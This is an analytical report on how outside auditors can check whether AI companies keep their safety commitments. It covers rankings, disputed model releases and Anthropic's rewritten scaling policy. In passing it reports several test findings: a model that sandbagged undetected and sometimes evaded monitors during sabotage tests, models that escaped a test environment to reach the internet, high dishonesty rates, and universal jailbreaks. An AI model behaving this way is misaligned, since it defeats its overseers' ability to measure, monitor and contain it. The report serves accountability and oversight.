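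Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can do more or less than it writes down. Their example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. They also graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn high marks for a clear danger threshold set too high to catch anything.

The frameworks also keep changing. The study used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has been grading frameworks on 65 criteria since at least July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and last updated its ratings in July 2026. Repeated grading on a fixed scale can show whether a company's promises are getting firmer or weaker.

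### The AI Safety Index

The broadest of these exercises is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The evidence runs to 3 June 2026 and includes news reports and test results as well as the companies' own documents. The institute also sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai completed.

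Seven outside experts graded the evidence. A reviewer gives each company one letter grade for a whole domain, and no formula connects that grade to the indicators. One reviewer might care most about whether a company has published risk thresholds, and another about who can stop a launch. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages them within each domain. It then averages the six domain scores to get the overall grade.

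| Company | Score | Overall grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

A good argument for letting reviewers choose their own weights is that fixed weights would let a company make up for having no plan to control a dangerous model by collecting points on a dozen easy disclosures. An expert can decide that the disclosures don't make up for the missing plan. However, outsiders can't reconstruct a grade. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, and not every reviewer graded every domain, so a C could mean that everyone gave a C or that half gave an A and half an F.

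Averaging the domains also sets weights, though less visibly. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten, yet each domain makes up a sixth of the result. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally, one on existential safety counts two and a half times as much as one on information sharing. The highest grade any company received on existential safety was D+. Reviewers also marked down the leading companies' frameworks, partly because those companies had weakened their pledges to pause development.

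A small difference in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C in this one because its score was 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. In one place, the institute's text still lists the new grade as a C+.

The five companies that answered the survey ranked first through fifth. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, or their answers may have given the reviewers more to credit. Both are probably true, and the index can't be used to separate their effects. Answering the survey is also one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit on that indicator as well as the chance to supply evidence. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing answers are unlikely to explain the whole drop, since reviewers also cited reports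 that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors.

The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret missing information. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. The lack of reports could mean either that no retaliation had occurred or that nobody had looked into it. All three companies got an F for governance.

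Mistral disputes its last place, arguing in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts. Mistral says customers can download its models and build in the controls their own setting requires. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as whether a developer stops users from removing safeguards by further training. But it does not explain why Mistral left the survey unanswered or has not published the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit. Axios also notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Those views probably affect how harsh the grades are more than how the companies rank.

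The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It adds that its focus on documented practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It also left out how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Wang and colleagues scored the same lack of disclosure as zero, so neither assessment shows which companies' weights are safe.

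### Where the rankings agree

| Company | White House promises (16 companies) | Safety frameworks (12 companies) | AI Safety Index (9 companies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83%, 1st | 33%, 2nd | 2.28, 2nd |
| Anthropic | 80%, 2nd | 34%, 1st | 2.66, 1st |
| Google | 77%, 3rd | 20%, 5th | 2.01, 3rd |
| Microsoft | 73%, 4th | 18%, joint 6th | not graded |
| Meta | 67%, joint 5th | 21%, 4th | 1.32, 4th |
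| Amazon | 67%, joint 5th | 18%, joint 6th | not graded |
| xAI | not graded | 16%, joint 8th | 0.65, 7th |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% differ because they use different standards. The 83% is based on promises for which the company had published some adequate evidence, while the 33% comes from comparing its framework with practice in the nuclear and aviation industries. Citing either score without its standard could make the company look nearly perfect or badly deficient.

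OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in all three rankings. The rankings are not fully independent, because the scorers read many of the same documents. SaferAI also supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the index's domain on safety frameworks, although the institute's reviewers gave the grades. A company that publishes a lot tends to do well under any of these methods, so the agreement is good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose more than their rivals, but only moderate evidence that they behave better.

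The disagreements are easier to explain. Google is well ahead of Meta in the index but a point behind it on frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that Meta's framework made more explicit commitments about modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google's relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The index also counts research and testing, where Google is stronger. Regardless of which company is safer, an auditor would find it easier to check whether Meta had kept its commitments.

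xAI shows how far a document and an outside view of the company can diverge. It was one of only three companies to score 50% or more for what its framework contained on risk culture. A few months later, the institute reported no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

None of these scores measures what a developer gave up to keep a promise, so a high score does not raise k, the number of tests a developer has passed by giving something up. To count those tests, an auditor has to go through the releases one at a time and compare each release date with the promises in force that day.

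## Checking model releases against the commitments in force

To check a release, an auditor finds the version of the company's framework that applied on the release date and lists what it required for a model of that kind. The auditor then looks in the system card for dated proof that the company did each of those things.

Finding the right version takes some care because companies revise their policies. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Four of them took effect between February and May 2026, starting with the rewritten third version. xAI (2026) published a new version of its framework on 30 June 2026, six months after the previous one. Companies also edit their system cards. xAI published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on 12 August and corrected the results of four tests in it five days later. An auditor who had saved only the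 corrected card would not know which figures xAI published at launch, so it helps to keep dated copies.

The Midas Project, a campaign group, brought most of the following disputes to public attention. Because the group looks for broken promises, its claims are worth checking against the frameworks and system cards.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a missing condition

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it was the company's first model to be rated "high" for cybersecurity. A model at this level removes bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI was not certain that the model could do this, but gave it the rating because it could not rule out the possibility.

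At this level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place and had therefore broken SB 53, which requires a company to follow its own framework.

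In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it reviewed the model's internal activity only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long operation such as a cyberattack without human direction.

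Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports OpenAI's fuller reply that the model had completed its full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

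The framework uses the words "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. A second table gives OpenAI some support, because it requires a misalignment report for models rated High in any category. Taken literally, this requirement would cover every model OpenAI had already rated High for biology, so the table makes more sense if it applies only to models with long-range autonomy.

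Still, the critics' reading of the safeguards column is more natural. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post from April 2025, gave the same reading ten months before the dispute, though it qualified that reading with "probably". OpenAI also had time to fix the wording. In the system card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, a November 2025 model, it wrote that it expected models to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

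The framework also lets a company argue, as part of its case on misalignment, that a model lacks the autonomy to cause harm. OpenAI could have accepted the critics' reading and made that argument in a report, but it would then have had to show that the model lacked autonomy. On its own reading, it could go ahead as long as nobody had shown that the model was autonomous. OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. When it was similarly unsure about the model's cyber capability, it took the cautious option.

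The other evidence in the card is mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the company wrote that the new model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's testing centre found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of work. But in tests by Irregular, an outside security lab, it solved none of the challenges in a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was very good at sabotaging AI research when told to, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do.

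An auditor with access to internal messages could check how staff understood the rule before the launch. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if the safety team already assumed in December that autonomy was a condition, but it would look like an excuse if the idea first appeared in the week of the release.

### Deep Think and its predecessor's evaluations

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. According to Gallagher, the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

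The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said Google had also run further safety evaluations and found the model safe to release. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that users had been using a frontier model for seven days while its evaluation was unpublished.

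The timing makes her inference plausible but does not prove it, since Google could have applied the same improvements to two products. The jump in the score is also hard to interpret, because part of it probably comes from the longer reasoning time and a puzzle test does not directly measure whether a model can help with a weapon. But the promise covers any material increase in performance, and most people would consider an increase from 31% to 85% material.

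Google promised in that passage to run evaluations, and it says it ran them. If it finished them before 12 February, it kept the promise. A log of which model Google tested and when would make this easy to verify, but the company has not published one.

### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework and said it planned to release an updated version within three months. It missed the resulting deadline of 10 May, as Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) reported, citing the Midas Project. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after that deadline.

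xAI's new framework had a numerical limit, which is rare. The condition for deployment was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", as quoted in the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. MASK measures how often a model's answer under pressure to lie conflicts with its answer when asked neutrally what it believes. xAI uses a modified version of the test, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

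xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, six days after the framework. The model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. xAI gave two reasons for releasing it anyway. It considered the model less capable than Grok 4 in areas open to misuse. It also did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so the MASK results did "not currently pose serious concerns".

These could be good reasons to exempt coding models, but the published limit had no such exemption. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts by itself, as coding agents do. xAI's one possible defence, that its text introduces the thresholds as ones it "may utilize", is weak because the limit itself is worded as a condition for release.

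This is the clearest breach among these cases, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the model was. The blog post's author thinks MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and calls a limit of 50% "comically bad". For an auditor, the breach is more useful as evidence about the company, which set aside its own release condition within a week.

Two later scores were just below the 50% limit. Grok 4 Fast had a dishonesty rate of 47% when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it did not, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*. Gallagher puts Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49%. The near-limit scores could be a coincidence, or xAI may have trained the models until they passed. Grok 4 Fast passed only when it reasoned first, so a framework needs to specify the setting in which a company must run the test.

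### The Astra releases and the missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. It has three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It also covers harmful manipulation, for which the company's approach is still "exploratory".

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026 by failing to publish a required assessment of loss-of-control risk. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a preview in June and in full in July, then GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a risk tier for any of them. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of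 its approach, and that a newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that it publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. This is not an explicit promise to publish a tier for each model. But OpenAI also identified its internal model report as the transparency report required by California's SB 53, under which developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments. Together, these passages suggest that the public should see some result for each category that OpenAI assessed.

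The omission hardly matters for cyberattacks, because OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in its *Safety overview* (2026), and its definition of that level matches the newer framework's definition of its top tier almost word for word. The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category for loss of control.

The overview reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and could "sometimes" evade OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks, in tests designed to provoke such behavior. To reach the second tier for loss of control, a model must, among other things, be able to "reliably" evade detection. OpenAI may have had good reason to place Astra in the first tier, but if it had published that decision, it would have had to explain why evading monitors "sometimes" did not count as doing so "reliably".

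The Critical rating also raises the question of whether OpenAI should have halted development, which may matter more than the question about the tiers. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The overview describes several new protections, including stricter isolation, monitoring of all the model's activity and an alignment test that can block internal use. An auditor would want to know when OpenAI adopted these as its standard and when it first had reason to believe that a model was Critical. If it had reason to believe this before it adopted the standard, it should have halted development until the standard was in place.

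Critics were already asking about this in July, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet. Calvin told Fortune that, from his reading, a model in internal use seemed to have met the Critical criteria. A check based on release dates can easily miss this kind of breach, because it would have happened before any launch.

### Lapses that a company reports itself

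In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and publicly reported four ways it had fallen short of the policy's full requirements. In the best-known case, it finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. Anthropic said the delay had let staff improve the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

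The other three lapses were technical. Anthropic had replaced the test tasks named in its policy without updating the policy. It had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish the safety margin it had promised. In some evaluations, it had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting the model reason step by step. This last lapse is potentially more serious than a three-day delay, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

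Whether such an admission counts for or against a company depends on whether reliable companies are more likely than unreliable ones to make it. Suppose a reliable developer would publish a lapse like this half the time and an unreliable one a quarter of the time. An auditor who had given the company a 50% chance of being reliable should then raise that to 67%. A company can notice a three-day delay only if somebody is tracking the dates, and one that has never reported a lapse may not be tracking them.

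But admitting a small lapse does a company little harm, so an unreliable company could do it to seem candid. Anthropic also responded to a missed deadline by doubling the time allowed, which could be sensible planning or the start of the drift that Rasmussen described. Overall, the disclosure counts slightly in Anthropic's favour. Similar admissions would be stronger evidence now that a company can be fined under SB 53 for what it admits, although the risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to admit less.

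### Shortened testing

A short testing period is better treated as a separate sign of pressure than as a breach, because the frameworks rarely set a minimum length. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess new models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient methods, including automated tests.

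Later that month, OpenAI built faster testing into its revised Preparedness Framework. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, which suit "a faster cadence of model deployment", and experts occasionally run slower studies. The company also wrote that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. *TechCrunch*'s report on the revision, *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025), linked this to competitive pressure to release models quickly. But the framework requires OpenAI to announce any such adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

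Less information is available for 2026. The GPT-5.3-Codex card reports that testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat a filter that blocks dangerous cyber requests, but it doesn't give start and end dates for tests of the final model. The testers worked in December and January with earlier models, GPT-5.2-thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that the newer model could change some results, "but likely not significantly". The company at least disclosed the mismatch, which is similar to the one in the earlier example, where the test version was three weeks old.

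Hours of testing are a poor measure of thoroughness. Testers in one part of that exercise spent 1,375 hours and found six universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the filter on every example tried. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI decided not to delay the launch over the six and said it would fix them.

A more useful question is whether a bad result could have stopped the launch. A bad result did stop a launch in September 2026, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

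### Sorting the cases

| Case | Category | What an auditor would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1, above the 50% limit | Clear breach | The release approval and any written exemption |
| Anthropic's evaluations, three days over the interval | Clear breach, minor and self-reported | The evaluation calendar and the test settings |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, no misalignment safeguards | Disputed wording, with the text favouring the critics | Messages from before launch on how staff read the rule |
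| GPT-5.6 and Astra, no published tiers | Disputed wording | The internal model reports and any tiers in them |
| xAI's framework, 102 days after its target date | Late document | Drafts, and the reason for the delay |
| Deep Think, additional evaluations unpublished | No public evidence | A dated test log and the model's identity |

The last column consists almost entirely of records that outsiders cannot see. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders on whether a model is safe to deploy, and they can reject its advice. OpenAI promised in the Preparedness Framework to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so an auditor could find out whether leaders had overruled it on GPT-5.3-Codex, but the public cannot. Lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI can make such records public, but usually long after the launch.

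### Why these cases give no breach rate

Counting known breaches isn't a reliable way to rank the companies, because nobody knows how many promises went unchecked. Suppose five companies each released six models in a year, with 20 checkable promises per release, or 600 promises in total. Four known breaches would be a rate of 0.7% if somebody had checked all 600 properly, but 10% if somebody had checked only 40.

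The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Campaigners have good reason to publicise the worst ones they find, which makes the industry look less reliable than it is. Breaches that leave no public trace make it look more reliable, and nobody can say which effect is larger. Companies that make precise promises are also easier to catch breaking them. xAI was caught because it had set a numerical limit and then published a score above it. If it had promised only to "consider" the results of honesty tests, the same release would not have been a breach.

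To estimate a rate, an auditor would need to choose releases at random, check every promise that applied to each one, and report the promises kept as well as those broken. With public documents alone, the auditor would have too little evidence to tell whether many of the promises were kept, as with Deep Think.

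## When companies rewrite their commitments or accept a cost to keep them

A company that doesn't want to keep a promise can change it. If the company follows its own procedure for amendments, an auditor who looks only for breaches will find none. A compliance record therefore needs the old wording, the new wording and the date of every change.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case. The company publishes the policy's old versions with a log of changes, and the employee who led the largest rewrite has defended it at length against criticism from people who had relied on the earlier text.

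### The pause commitment before 2026

The policy is built on AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which are sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more dangerous. The ASL-3 safeguards, for example, are meant to keep people from using a model to make biological weapons and to keep criminals from stealing its weights. In the 2023 version, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell short of what its models required.

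Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was more specific. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. If the company could not show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

Each version also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions under certain conditions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes how those conditions broadened. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. This clause, which was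 in a footnote by version 2.2, required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act.

The log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July edition, covers nine versions. These are the changes that matter most to an auditor:

| Version | In force from | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First pause commitment |
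| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer interval between evaluations; wider way out |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general pause commitment; new risk reports and roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | An outside trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
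| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | At least 200 employees see unredacted risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

The change in version 2.1 shows how easily an auditor can miss an amendment. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. The release complied with the policy then in force, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had set capability thresholds for ASL-4 without publishing the detailed warning tests it first promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had a rigorous process for updates. It had disclosed the change in a changelog and a marked-up PDF, but not in the main version history.

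### What version 3.0 changed

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its ASL-3 protections among its own plans. The old policy would have required security against theft by states for a model that dramatically sped up AI research, but Anthropic moved that measure to its recommendations for the industry. It wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

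Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen".

An appendix lists three situations in which rivals' conduct would affect its own:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
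- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their safety.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. In version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

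Suppose Anthropic is within a few weeks of two competitors, one careful and one careless. The appendix would not require Anthropic to delay, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe. Yet race models predict the most corner-cutting when a race is close. The burden of proof has also moved, since doubt about a model used to trigger restrictions, while doubt about a competitor now means that no delay is required. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may also pause in other cases, and in the July text Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" doing so. An auditor could check whether Anthropic discussed a pause, but not whether it considered one strongly enough.

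### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he gives his own views, not the company's.

He writes that a unilateral pause was never a core goal. The policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards quickly, test practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. They partly worked. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, which he doubts it would have done without a public target that many departments had to meet. In his view, that target was ambitious but achievable, while the next ones were not achievable. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years,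 and he saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed thieves in that time without stopping development, potentially for years, or slowing it about as much.

This distorted the company's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company and, he thought, do the public little good. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it. He argues that a risk report should be easier to write honestly if it doesn't automatically trigger a pause or slowdown.

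Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would alert anyone. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot yet convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic, for example, switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out a risk. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused in that zone would look alarmist, and that some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

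He argues more generally that nobody can yet write good binding rules for AI. In his view, a bad rule diverts safety staff and encourages people to satisfy its letter, and a burdensome one turns colleagues against safety work. He would rather see companies compete on the quality of their reports than on the wording of their policies. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, and says a rewrite at the last moment would have sent a much worse signal.

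He concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and that the new policy does little to ensure that the reports will be good. He also thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document.

Some outside evidence supports his account of the pressure. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it added that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 then removed that threshold. The timing looks bad, though crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause if ASL-3 security was in place. It would have required a written case on misalignment, and Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk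 that day anyway.

If Karnofsky is right, an auditor should put less trust in Anthropic's earlier findings that its models were below the higher thresholds, because the people who made those findings knew that the opposite result could require a pause. But his argument doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop its commitment to pause. The pressure came from having the company judge its own models, and Anthropic could have kept the commitment and had an outsider judge them instead. Karnofsky replies that external review is still experimental and that suitable reviewers are hard to find. That objection is reasonable in 2026, but it weakens as outsiders complete more reviews.

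### The case that Anthropic broke a promise

Critics mostly accept that the old policy was unworkable, but they object that Anthropic benefited from it for more than two years. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not secure its models against state-backed hackers. Habryka had thought that level of security was unachievable and had expected Anthropic to change the requirement before having to meet it.

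The critics also have written evidence. When a sceptic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear". After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had been describing what the policy contained, not promising that it would never change. Habryka found this evasive, since nobody can predict what a company will do from a commitment it can drop whenever it likes.

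Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He still counts the change as a broken promise, because people had relied partly on that promise when deciding whether to support the company. He also expects the change to make future agreements between companies harder.

Anthropic did not breach its policy as written. The board could amend it, and Anthropic had warned in the footnote that it might lower its safeguards if competitors were careless. An auditor should record the pause as a withdrawn commitment, not as a passed or failed test, because Anthropic never had to choose whether to honour it. But the company had described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and it let outsiders rely on that description. A cautious auditor would give less credit to its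 next promise until an occasion arises when keeping it would require a sacrifice.

### What GovAI thinks was lost and gained

Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the rewrite and ended with a fairly positive one. They think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because such a release will now cause less of a scandal. Anthropic also gave up its promise to write a case on misalignment at the lower research threshold. It used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors lagged, but it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs too or if it has a clear lead.

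In return, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of dated safety goals and regular risk reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment it would not have kept. They worry most that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding the new disclosures.

Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic sets the roadmap's goals and grades its own progress. By April it had reported meeting two: launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. An auditor can verify both, but launching a project is much easier than making it work. Williams and Freund suggest firmer promises that would add little burden, such as minimum staffing for the goals or board approval before the release of very capable models.

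Another of their criticisms is now somewhat weaker. They argued in March that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, and answer to a government agency with power to act. "Transparency alone is no longer sufficient", it wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Publishing a proposal requires little of a company, so an auditor would also want to know what its lobbyists asked for in private.

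### The binding document and the voluntary one

None of these changes affected Anthropic's legal compliance framework. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), the company published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. The framework describes how Anthropic assesses the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of sabotage and loss of control. It also covers how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that this framework would be its compliance document, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might exceed or differ from the law's requirements.

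The announcement praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their transparency practices "as competition intensifies". About two months later, Anthropic openly dropped the pause commitment from the voluntary policy. If that policy is not part of its compliance framework, California's rule that a company must justify material changes did not apply, and an auditor checking only the framework would have missed the biggest change in the company's safety promises.

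Each document covers things the other leaves out. Version 3.0, for example, omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which the compliance framework covers. An auditor therefore needs a single list of promises that shows which document each promise comes from and whether anybody can enforce it. A finding of "complied" should name the document, especially in Illinois, where the compulsory audits will check companies against their legal frameworks.

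Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legally binding document has a legitimate use. If Anthropic could be fined for breaking any sentence of its voluntary policy, its lawyers would probably remove the ambitious commitments. The arrangement becomes misleading when a company advertises the detailed policy to customers and recruits but is legally answerable only for the less detailed document.

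### Weakened pledges at other companies

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making them depend on what competitors do. The changes were rather different from one another.

OpenAI's pledge is weaker because its 2025 framework is partly conditional, with a clause that lets the company adjust safeguards after a rival's release. The framework still requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level.

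Google's retreat is easier to see in the wording of its Frontier Safety Framework. In the first version, from May 2024, Google wrote that it would pause development or deployment, or take further protective steps, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic took a similar position a year later, and its change got much more publicity than Google's.

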